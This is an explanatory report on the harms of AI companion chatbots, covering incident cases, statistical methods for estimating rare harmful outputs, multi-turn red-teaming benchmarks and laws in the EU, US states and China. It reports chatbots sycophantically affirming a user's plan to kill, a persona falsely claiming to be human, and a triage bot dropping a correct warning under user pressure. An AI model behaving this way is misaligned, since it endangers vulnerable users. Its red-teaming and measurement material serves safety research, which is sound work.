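The toy robot Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a violent game and started chatting about the game. This is a random failure, because nobody intended it and nothing in the design encouraged it. More testing will find such failures, and filters will reduce them. If a bad reply occurs once in 10,000 conversations and a filter catches 99 per cent of bad replies, one will reach a user in every million conversations.

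Reassuring Chail was a failure the design encouraged, because many customers want a companion that readily agrees. Asking the model for a second reply would not help much, since it would probably agree again. Developers have to change what they reward in training, or what a character does when a user starts talking about a real killing. This may make the product less popular, as OpenAI found when it replaced GPT-4o.

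Meta's rules permitted chatbots to claim to be real and invite users to meet them. A filter that enforced those rules perfectly would have let Big sis Billie's invitation through. The fix in this case is to change the rules, which is technically easy but requires a manager to admit that they are wrong. The design also contributed, since the persona began flirting with a man who had typed a single letter.

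A developer who mistakes an encouraged or permitted failure for a random one will add a better filter and see little improvement. Random faults may also be the smaller part of the problem. Jiao and colleagues sorted 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children by the failure most directly responsible. They attributed 779 to the way people deployed, designed or governed the product, 297 to misuse, 196 to the model's technical behaviour and 59 to the handling of private data.

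One paper counts Setzer's death among 146 incidents of over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design, and argues that a long relationship can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. That is plausible, but it is an interpretation of press reports, not a finding about the cause. Two people who sorted the same incidents agreed only moderately on the type of failure. News stories also tend to cover a product and its victims more than how the company trained the model, which probably makes technical faults look rarer than they are.

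### What the known cases can't show

The public knows about most of these products because something went wrong, so the cases can't show how common such harm is. If 20 people sue a company over injuries its chatbot caused, the total number of injured users could be 100 or 100,000, depending on whether one in five of them sues or one in 5,000.

Collections of incidents have the same problem. The AI Incident Database relies on news reports, almost all in English. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) mentions a prolific contributor who stopped looking for more reports on an incident when time ran out, so the number of reports is a poor measure even of press attention. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that such databases define an incident as a single event, so a user's withdrawal from friends over a year would be unlikely to appear in them.

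Even a rising incident count is hard to interpret, because it can reflect more reporting, more use, or more harm per use, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They looked for cases in which an American user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching reports for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

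They then estimated the actual numbers from OpenAI's figures and data on chatbot use.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching reports in the database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, reports rose sixfold while the chatbots became nearly twice as safe per conversation. The total number of bad responses still went up, because use grew faster than safety improved.

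The estimates in the millions are probably far too high, because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult test conversations to ordinary ones. The trend is more reliable if the overestimate was about the same in both years. The group gave a 59 per cent chance that use was rising while harm per use fell or held steady, and a 10 per cent chance that harm per use was rising. In the remaining 32 per cent or so, the trend was too unclear to classify.

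Choosing cases because they went badly also makes their features look more dangerous than they are. The same features appear in milder cases. Darth Vader stayed in character, and one model wrote his lines for every player without a person approving them first, yet the worst known result was swearing. The dealer's chatbot agreed with everything Bakke told it. Jessie was warm to lonely people, who felt better for a while. To measure how much each feature adds to the risk, researchers would need records of similar products that caused no harm, which incident databases leave out.

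## How rare outputs are estimated and reduced before release

Before releasing a product, a company has no lawsuits or incident reports about it to learn from, so it has to rely on tests. Most tests of a well-behaved model find no serious failures. The failure rates that such a result can rule out depend mainly on the number of trials.

### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails with probability p in each of N independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately

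p = 3 / N,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After N trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/N. A thousand clean trials therefore rule out failure rates above 0.3 per cent, but a rate of 0.1 per cent remains quite possible.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Reading time at five minutes per trial |
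|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years |

Even three million clean trials would leave room for one bad output a day in a product with a million daily conversations.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends applying it when a drug is described as safe because no serious side effect appeared in a trial. The paper also suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. The length of the study is a particular problem when testing companion chatbots.

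In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to eight widely used sets of AI safety tests, the largest of which has 2,100 items. Passing every test in one popular set of 520 harmful requests rules out only failure rates above 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. Kaur argues against dismissing such tests, because they work well for common failures. For example, about 600 trials without a failure rule out one that occurs once in 200 trials, such as Grok's sexualised images of children.

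Testing is much less informative about rare failures. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 independent trials and wants to know whether a model has a certain failure rate or only half that rate. Kaur calculates that if the higher rate is below about 14 in a million, even seeing no failures won't double the odds in favour of the lower rate.

Many test sets also contain fewer independent trials than they appear to, because their makers write many prompts from a few templates. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of prompts per template and c is the correlation between results from the same template. With 1,000 prompts in groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the test set is equivalent to 294 independent prompts, and the limit rises from 0.3 per cent to roughly 1 per cent. For a similar reason, 100 messages sent to a chatbot count as one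 trial if the tester chooses each message in light of the last reply.

Test prompts may also be unlike anything users write. Kaur compared two popular test sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the test sets may still resemble what attackers send. But unless something links the test prompts to real ones, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use.

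### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Recording each trial as a pass or a failure doesn't show how likely the model is to fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply on one try in 50, or on one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures a request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single sampled response to it shows a given behaviour.

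From these probabilities the group, most of whom worked at Anthropic, derives two measures of risk for a deployment that will receive n queries. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. The *aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour if the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ enormously. If 30,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the worst-query risk is 0.01 per cent but the aggregate risk is 95 per cent. A developer who looked only for especially dangerous queries would find none, yet should expect about three bad replies.

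To forecast the worst query in a large deployment, Jones and colleagues start with a small test of 100 to 1,000 queries. They convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that these scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit that line to the test results and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

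Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The tenfold increase in queries has reduced the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase will also reduce it by a quarter.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
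|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

In this invented example, no query in the test fails more often than about once in 1,000 tries, but a million queries would probably include one that fails about once in 18 tries.

In its main experiment, the group used model-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It forecast the risk from the worst of up to 90,000 queries and then measured it. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72 per cent of the time. The group's method, which fits a curve to only the ten highest scores, gave forecasts that were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that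 are too high, because a developer who sees them is more likely to release the model.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If this average and the 72 per cent cover the same forecasts, the misses were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, which is more than a thousandfold. The method usually gives a useful estimate but sometimes a very wrong one. A developer can't tell which until the real queries arrive.

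To save computing power, the team mostly measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence rather than the chance of any reply that would do the same damage. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole replies many times and checked them for a telling word. In three-quarters of those cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would pass 50 per cent.

Jones and colleagues ran another experiment that is closer to a site like Character.AI, where users write the characters. They had a model write 100,000 sets of instructions that gave an AI assistant different jobs and personalities, and tested whether any of them would make it choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on questions where no personality in the small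 test had pushed the probability past one half, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. A company could in principle test 1,000 characters and forecast the worst result among a million, though multiple-choice answers are a poor substitute for what a character says in conversation with a user who trusts it.

All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. This is reasonable for a mature product with stable users, but it would have failed for ChatGPT, whose users sought personal advice much more in 2025 than a year earlier. The experiments also covered deployments only up to 1,000 times larger than the tests, whereas a popular chatbot receives billions of queries.

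### Sampling from a less safe copy

A forecast of this kind needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring a small one by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues needed more than three million replies from Llama-3.1-8B to show that the share of harmful requests it answers at least once rises from 1.6 per cent on one try to 74 per cent over 10,000 tries. Their main contribution is using importance sampling to estimate such numbers with fewer samples.

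The idea works with dice. The chance of rolling five sixes in a row with a fair die is 1 in 7,776, so a person who wanted to measure it by rolling would be busy for a long time. With a loaded die that shows a six half the time, five sixes come up once in 32 attempts. Each success with the loaded die is 243 times as likely as with the fair one, so the person counts it as 1/243 of a success. The answer comes out right:

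1/32 × 1/243 = 1/7,776.

Angell and colleagues use a deliberately less safe copy of the model as the loaded die. They draw k replies from the copy and have a judge, which is another model, mark each reply as harmful (h = 1) or not (h = 0). Each harmful reply then counts in proportion to how likely the real model was to write it:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P(x) / Q(x),

where P(x) is the probability of reply x under the real model and Q(x) its probability under the copy. On average the estimate equals the true rate, but it varies a great deal if the copy is too different from the original, so the team also searched for the copy that gave the steadiest results.

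The estimates matched brute-force measurements with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful replies 95 per cent of the time.

Some estimates are far smaller, down to five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. Nobody can check a figure that small by ordinary sampling. If the real model can produce a kind of harmful output that the less safe copy doesn't, the method will tend to miss it and the estimate will be too low.

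The group also measured sycophancy, which matters more for companion chatbots than whether they answer criminals' questions. They gave two models 20 harmless but leading questions and estimated how often each model would flatter or give in to the user. Sycophantic replies were rarer than invented facts, and the new method's advantage was largest for sycophancy. But the researchers picked questions that invited sycophancy because typical questions would have produced too little of it to measure, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would be flattered.

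Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated risk. The team had another model rephrase 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to bypass the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst rephrasing. A developer who tests only one wording of each dangerous question may therefore misjudge the risk by a factor of 100,000 or more.

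Even so, a sample of 30 per cent of the rephrased requests was enough to predict the worst-case risk among the other 70 per cent. The split was random, so nearly every request in the larger group closely resembled one in the smaller group. Requests from new users would presumably be less similar to the sample.

Importance sampling requires access to the model's internal workings, which a company has for its own models or for open-weight ones such as those Character.AI adapted. A toy maker that rents a model from OpenAI doesn't have that access and would have to ask OpenAI for the estimates.

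### One good answer and many

Models can also be inconsistent when nobody is trying to get a harmful answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They grouped the prompts into families of four close variants and tested 18 models on them.

The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries across a whole family, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent. They reached 100 per cent when one success in several tries was enough, so they mostly had the ability but used it unreliably. Some drop is inevitable, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time if its errors are independent.

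Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four tries, so error rates in everyday use are probably lower than in their tests. The wrong answers are also harmless and thousands of times more common than the one-in-a-million outputs that matter in an AI companion. But a model can score 97 per cent on the exam and still fail questions a child could answer.

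Safety tests that sample each request only once can miss rare harmful replies. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that single replies from Llama-3.1-8B matched the majority verdict over 20 replies for 92.5 per cent of requests. It recommends sampling at least three replies per request. This is a good way to learn how a model usually behaves, but a majority vote hides tail risk, because a request that produces 19 refusals and one set of instructions for a poison would count as safe.

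### Trying to remove every injury from a story

In a 2022 experiment, Redwood Research tried to lower a system's failure rate, using fiction as a safe stand-in for work in which one mistake could be catastrophic. The researchers wanted a filter that would keep every injury out of the stories. They hoped to achieve this through *adversarial training*, in which people search for failures and developers train the system on the ones they find.

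Ziegler and colleagues did this in three rounds. Contractors first looked for injuries that the filter would let through, a language model then paraphrased what they had found, and finally the contractors searched again with software that suggested changes. Contractors could still find failures afterwards, but it took them about twice as long. They needed 26 minutes on average with the software, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20.

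Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The filter missed two of the 2,447 injurious test snippets before the training and two afterwards. Its miss rate was low mainly because the team set a very strict threshold, discarding any sentence that the filter rated as having more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of containing an injury. The test was also too small to show an improvement, since even a perfect filter would not have scored significantly better. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 0.01 to 0.3 per cent.

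Redwood estimated that finding one failure would cost about $10,000 by checking random stories and about $8 with a contractor using the software. This somewhat overstates the contractors' advantage, because they could write sentences that the story model would almost never have produced. But the difference explains why developers search for failures deliberately, although such searches can't show how common failures are.

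Four months after the paper, Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that the team had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. Random samples still contained failures, and adversarial training had not made them rarer. The filter also still missed blatant injuries. After about 40 minutes of trying, a colleague wrote a sentence in which a character dies instantly and gruesomely, and the filter assigned it a 0.1 per cent chance of containing an injury.

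Ziegler suggested several reasons. The team had told contractors to get the filter's score as low as possible, which steered them toward borderline injuries and left few blatant ones in the training data. The team had updated the filter only once while the contractors were using the best software. Part of the apparent gain may have come from the filter learning to recognise the contractors' style. The filter was also a small model, and some of its mistakes came from poor reading comprehension. Ziegler did not conclude that adversarial training can't work. A much larger model would surely do better today.

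Redwood's strict threshold is harder to use in an AI companion. Its filter could reject more than half of the story model's proposed sentences because discarding them did no harm. When a user says they want to die, a companion has fewer harmless replies to choose from, and a curt refusal may itself do harm.

Newer methods try to apply the strictest checks only where they are needed. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts at least how many replies a model will probably give to a prompt before one is unsafe. A developer can put prompts with low numbers through a slower, stricter check and let the rest pass quickly. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest that, after release, a company could track the highest elicitation probability it has seen so far and step in when it approaches a dangerous level, before anybody has received the output.

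Both ideas work best when a single prompt reveals the danger, which Chail's question about going early would not have done.

### Tests that last for many turns

A companion's failure may take many messages to develop, so a test needs a simulated user. Angell and colleagues explain how importance sampling could be extended to whole conversations of this kind, but they haven't tried it. One difficulty is that a conversation's weight is the product of the weights of its replies. Suppose each reply's weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, for an average of 1. After 30 replies, a few conversations would have very large weights and most would have weights near zero, so 1,000 simulated conversations would provide about as much information as a single ordinary conversation. Using the less safe copy for only a few of the replies would reduce this problem.

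Several groups published simpler multi-turn tests in 2026. *SIM-UT* (2026) had simulated patients talk to medical triage chatbots for up to ten turns. In one exchange, the chatbot correctly identified an emergency, the patient played down the symptom without adding any medical information, and the chatbot withdrew its warning. A test that ended with the first reply would have scored this exchange as a success. Critics of AI companions worry about the same fault, which is giving in to a user who would rather not hear something.

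*CoMPASS* (2026) measures how far chatbots reinforce *parasocial* behaviour, in which a user treats a one-sided attachment as a real relationship. A language model plays a user who grows more attached, going a step further each time the chatbot accepts the relationship. The researchers tested eight leading models with four kinds of user and five patterns of conversation, one of them a control without escalation. They ran each combination five times, producing 800 conversations of up to 12 turns, and had two language models judge them.

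Under the exact version of the rule of three, five conversations without a failure rule out only failure rates above 45 per cent. Even the 80 conversations per model that did escalate could rule out only rates above about 4 per cent. That is enough to compare how readily models encourage attachment, which is a common behaviour, but far too few to find a failure that might affect one user in 100,000, such as a model encouraging that user to die.

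Researchers also have to decide where the simulated user's words come from, and each option has drawbacks. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) used written instructions to simulate users with delusional beliefs whose distress rises in stages. One of these users believes their relationship with the chatbot is real and starts ignoring friends' calls. Written instructions make it easy to test every model with the same kind of user, but they can include only the kinds of decline the researchers thought of.

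*AI Psychosis* (2026) bases its simulated users on real people's Reddit posts because the researchers had no record of those people talking to chatbots. The posts give the simulated users realistic concerns and writing styles, but people may write very differently to strangers on a forum than to a chatbot companion they love.

*DelusionEval* (2026) starts from real transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals. But each user's later messages depended on the chatbot's earlier replies, so the transcripts can't show whether a user would have calmed down, argued or left if the chatbot had disagreed.

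Some evidence suggests that the choice of simulator has little effect on the results. *FIGS* (2026) reran 100 conversations about sycophancy with three different language models playing the user. Depending on the simulator, a DeepSeek model was sycophantic in 38 to 42 per cent of conversations, a Gemini model in 67 to 72 per cent, and a GLM model in 57 to 64 per cent. Samples of 100 conversations could easily miss differences of less than about ten points. The simulators were also all language models, so they may differ from human users in the same ways. For example, none is likely to behave like a user who disappears for several days and returns drunk.

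### When judges disagree

Someone also has to decide which replies count as failures. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time, which is too often for their ratings to reliably measure a failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations.

Human raters agreed much more often in *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models adapt to a user's state. They checked 360 cases for replies below a minimum standard of safety and found 13, or 3.6 per cent. They disagreed on only one case, so their agreement was 99.7 per cent. This is clearly better than the roughly 93 per cent expected if they had flagged cases at random at the same low rate. A likely explanation is that OpenAI's clinicians had to judge whether a reply fully met a detailed standard, while these raters only had to spot unacceptable replies. If so, people may agree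 well enough about the worst outputs even when they can't agree on what a good companion would say.

*PresenceBench* recorded six failures in 72 cases when the models followed a policy for responding to the user's state, against one in 72 without it. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance, so a developer wouldn't know whether the policy had made the models more dangerous.

A language model can judge far more conversations than people can, but when failures are very rare, most of the conversations it flags will be false alarms. People can check the flagged conversations. If the model wrongly flags one in 1,000, they would have to read about 3,000 false alarms from three million tests. Nobody would read the failures it missed. It would probably most often miss long, affectionate conversations that slowly isolate someone.

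### Testing for the users most at risk

A developer can get much more out of a limited number of tests by choosing whom to simulate. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a user in crisis. In 3,000 conversations drawn at random, only about three would, and three good replies prove very little. If the developer instead simulates 3,000 users in crisis and sees no failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate in such conversations below one in 1,000. The rate of these failures among all conversations is then below

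0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million, a limit that would have taken three million random conversations to establish.

This only works if the simulated users behave like real ones and the developer knows how common crises are. OpenAI's published figures already give a rough idea of how often some kinds of crisis occur. The method also can't measure dangers that nobody thought to simulate. A test matching Chail's case, for example, would have needed a simulated user who was lonely, devoted to his companion and planning to kill the Queen. But a company can include users who describe a plan to hurt someone without predicting those details.

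Harm that builds over weeks is harder to test for, because a simulated user has no life outside the chat, so testers cannot observe whether it stops seeing friends. They have to measure what the chatbot does, such as encouraging attachment, and assume that this leads to harm. Kaur points out that medicine accepts such a substitute measure only if it predicts the real outcome in the people concerned. Nobody has yet shown that a model's score on a 12-turn attachment test predicts what happens to lonely people who use the model for a year.

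Researchers would have to follow real users to measure the rate of serious harm. To rule out a rate above one user in 100,000 over six months, a company would need to follow about 300,000 people for that long and find no cases, which is impossible before release. The company could release the product to only those 300,000 people first, but if the true rate were one in 100,000, about three of them would be seriously harmed during the trial.

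## How laws and safety standards sort products now

The rules that apply to a product partly determine how carefully a company tests it before release. European Union law sorts AI systems mainly by the use their makers intend. California, New York and China have rules for companion chatbots as a product type, and other laws ban particular outputs regardless of which product generates them.

| Rule | What mainly decides whether it applies | Status in early December 2026 |
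|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk duties | The maker's intended use | Begin in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as toys |
| EU AI Act: chatbot disclosure | Direct contact with people | In force since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: bans on sexual imagery | What the system generates, and its safeguards | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | What the chatbot is capable of | In force since January 2026 |
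| New York's Article 47 | Whether the chatbot simulates a lasting relationship | In force since November 2025 |
| New York's Article 48 | Almost any chatbot, with narrow exemptions | Begins on 1 January 2027 |
| China's interim measures | Whether the service imitates a person | In force since July 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | Publication of intimate images without consent | Fully in force since May 2026 |

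### Intended use: the EU AI Act

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The Act bans some practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, and requires the makers of chatbots and image generators to disclose that AI is involved. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the current definitions, including that of a system's "intended purpose", which is the use its provider has in mind, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. How a product is classified therefore depends in large part on how its provider describes it.

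The high-risk areas include biometrics, education and employment, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, for example, so its maker must manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties start on 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Companionship is not among the high-risk areas, so an ordinary companion chatbot that breaks none of the bans has to meet only the disclosure rules.

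Sorting products this way lets a company find out which rules apply before it has any users, and a regulator doesn't have to test the model first. It suits a hiring tool, which does one job. But the Act defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is, and a product's intended purpose is a poor guide to either when people use the product for something else, such as treating a game character as a therapist.

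Under the Act, an incident is "serious" if it leads, even indirectly, to a death. But only the makers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents. A small company could therefore learn of a death linked to its companion chatbot and have no duty under the Act to report it.

The disclosure rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, a chatbot's maker must ensure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The notice that opened Big sis Billie's chats might have come early enough, though a regulator could object that the persona then contradicted it by claiming to be real. Wongbandue also did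 not fit the rule's description of a careful person.

Anyone who publishes a deepfake must normally disclose that it is artificial. The duty is lighter for evidently creative, satirical or fictional works, whose makers can disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. A film-maker could presumably do so in the credits. This allowance affects only the form of disclosure, so it doesn't make a harmful image lawful or exempt a role-play chatbot from the separate duty to tell users that it is an AI.

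Two of the Act's older bans could apply to a companion chatbot whatever its purpose. One covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both require that the system materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion need not be intended, which helps a victim's case. But it is unclear whether flattery a model has learnt from users' ratings counts as purposeful manipulation, or whether loneliness counts as a social situation. By February 2026, a year after these bans took effect, no authority had announced action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

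Toys come under the high-risk rules by another route. As first passed, the Act covered AI that was a safety component of a toy, or was itself the toy, if the toy needed a safety assessment by an outside body. A component can count as a safety component if its failure endangers people's health. A chatbot that teaches a child to light matches might qualify, but this is untested so far. The rules for AI in toys start on 2 August 2028, according to IDPC's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*. Ordinary toy safety law continues to apply in the meantime.

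### Type of product: California, New York and China

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies, can sustain a relationship over several conversations, and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". The law firm ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* points out that the maker doesn't have to have designed it for that purpose, so the law probably covers most general-purpose language models. ChatGPT would count, although OpenAI didn't launch it as a companion.

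The law exempts chatbots used only for customer service and similar business tasks, as well as simple voice assistants. It exempts a video game character only if the character sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The game exemption therefore depends partly on what the character is able to say. A character with prewritten lines clearly qualifies. It is very hard to prove that a character run by a language model, like Fortnite's Darth Vader, cannot discuss these topics, because tests that find no failures only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

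Operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, publish its details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it isn't one. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They don't first have to persuade a court that an app is a product, an argument the judge in Garcia's case accepted only in part.

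From July 2027, operators must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service. A rising number could mean that more users are in distress or that the operator got better at noticing them. Like OpenAI's figures on distressed users, the count won't measure how often the chatbot gave a harmful reply.

Operators could avoid the extra duties towards minors by not knowing which users were minors. On 10 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a second law, SB 1119. Operators must now work out every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), whose title refers to Adam Raine. The law, which OpenAI supported, also limits how long minors can chat and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning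 teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that developers must also assess the risks to children, show what they did to remove them, and submit to an independent audit. These duties concern particular harms. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, listed foreseeable physical harm and severe, foreseeable psychological harm to "a reasonable child". If courts take that to mean a typical child, an audit could miss replies that are dangerous mainly to a child already in crisis.

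One of New York's two laws, Article 47 of its General Business Law, has applied since 5 November 2025 to chatbots that simulate a lasting human relationship, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). Its definition is slightly narrower than California's because it mentions remembering users and sending them unprompted questions (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*). Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users that they are talking to an AI at the start of each session and every three hours (Rockland County Business Journal).

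Governor Kathy Hochul signed the other law, Article 48, on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation and lists 12 features that operators may not provide to minors. Most are kinds of output, such as encouraging self-harm, telling a child to keep the chats secret, flattering the user, and suggesting that the chatbot is human or has human emotions. An operator can offer these features only after checking that the user is an adult, and the user's word isn't enough.

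Article 48 exempts a customer service chatbot only if it is unable to talk about anything else. DPD's chatbot would not have qualified, because it also wrote poetry. The law has no exemption for games, so an AI Darth Vader in a game would apparently break it by suggesting to a 12-year-old that it feels anger. The maximum penalty for that is $25,000 per violation, the same as for encouraging suicide, though a court can impose less.

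A penalty for each violation does make the cost of rare failures grow with the number of users. Suppose minors in New York hold 100,000 conversations a day with a chatbot, and one in 100,000 contains a banned output. If each output counts as a violation, the operator could owe up to

365 × $25,000 ≈ $9.1 million

a year. But the law bans "design features" that generate such outputs, so a court may have to decide whether one stray reply is enough.

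One item on New York's list could make chatbots less safe. It forbids them from using information about a minor's health from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. This would stop a companion chatbot from exploiting what a child confided last week, but as written it also seems to forbid OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry signs of suicidal intent from one conversation to the next.

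Five Chinese government bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and these took effect on 15 July. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) mentions users' emotional dependence among the growing concerns about such services. A December 2025 draft covered public services that deliberately imitate human personality and ways of communicating, but not companies' internal tools, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* A definition like that might have excluded a general assistant that people merely happened to confide in, whereas California's would include it.

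The draft also barred certain content, including obscenity, violence and threats to national security, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). Who had to follow the rules therefore depended on the type of product, while the bans applied to its output.

### Output: abuse imagery and the Take It Down Act

Many countries ban sexual images of children, whatever tool made them. Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has also banned certain systems that generate such images, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The Council and Parliament added this ban in 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission had not proposed it.

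A company breaks the new rule by selling a system that is meant to produce these images. It also breaks the rule if the images are a foreseeable, reproducible result of the system's design and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the images, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and must correct misuse that people report. The maker of a general-purpose image editor can therefore break the rule without ever intending the editor for sexual images. The ban came too late to cover the pictures that Grok made in January, which regulators are investigating under other laws.

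The Act sets no maximum failure rate, so it is unclear how many banned images a safeguard could let through and still count as reliable. The "nudification ban" is also narrower than its name suggests. A picture that puts a woman in an ordinary bikini shows neither intimate parts nor a sexual act, so many of Grok's images would probably fall outside the ban. AI Dungeon's stories probably would too, because the European definition of child abuse material covers images and live performances, not text.

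In the United States, the Take It Down Act made it a crime from 19 May 2025 to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images of people without their consent, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts must also remove such an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), the federal agency that enforces this duty. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* lists social media, messaging, image-sharing and gaming services among these platforms. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the fine as $53,088 per violation.

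A platform has the same duty to remove an image whether the platform exists for business, games or jokes. That duty begins only after someone has made, posted and reported the image. The person pictured also has to find it first, which is difficult if it is circulating in a private group. At its average rate in early January, Grok would have posted about 840,000 more images of all kinds in 48 hours.

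Bans on outputs work best when the output is recognisably harmful on its own. An investigator can usually recognise an abuse image without knowing who asked for it. The sentence "It's alright to go earlier than planned", however, was dangerous only because Chail was planning to kill the Queen. A law could ban encouraging violence, but an investigator would need the rest of the conversation to apply it.

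### Rating hazards in cars

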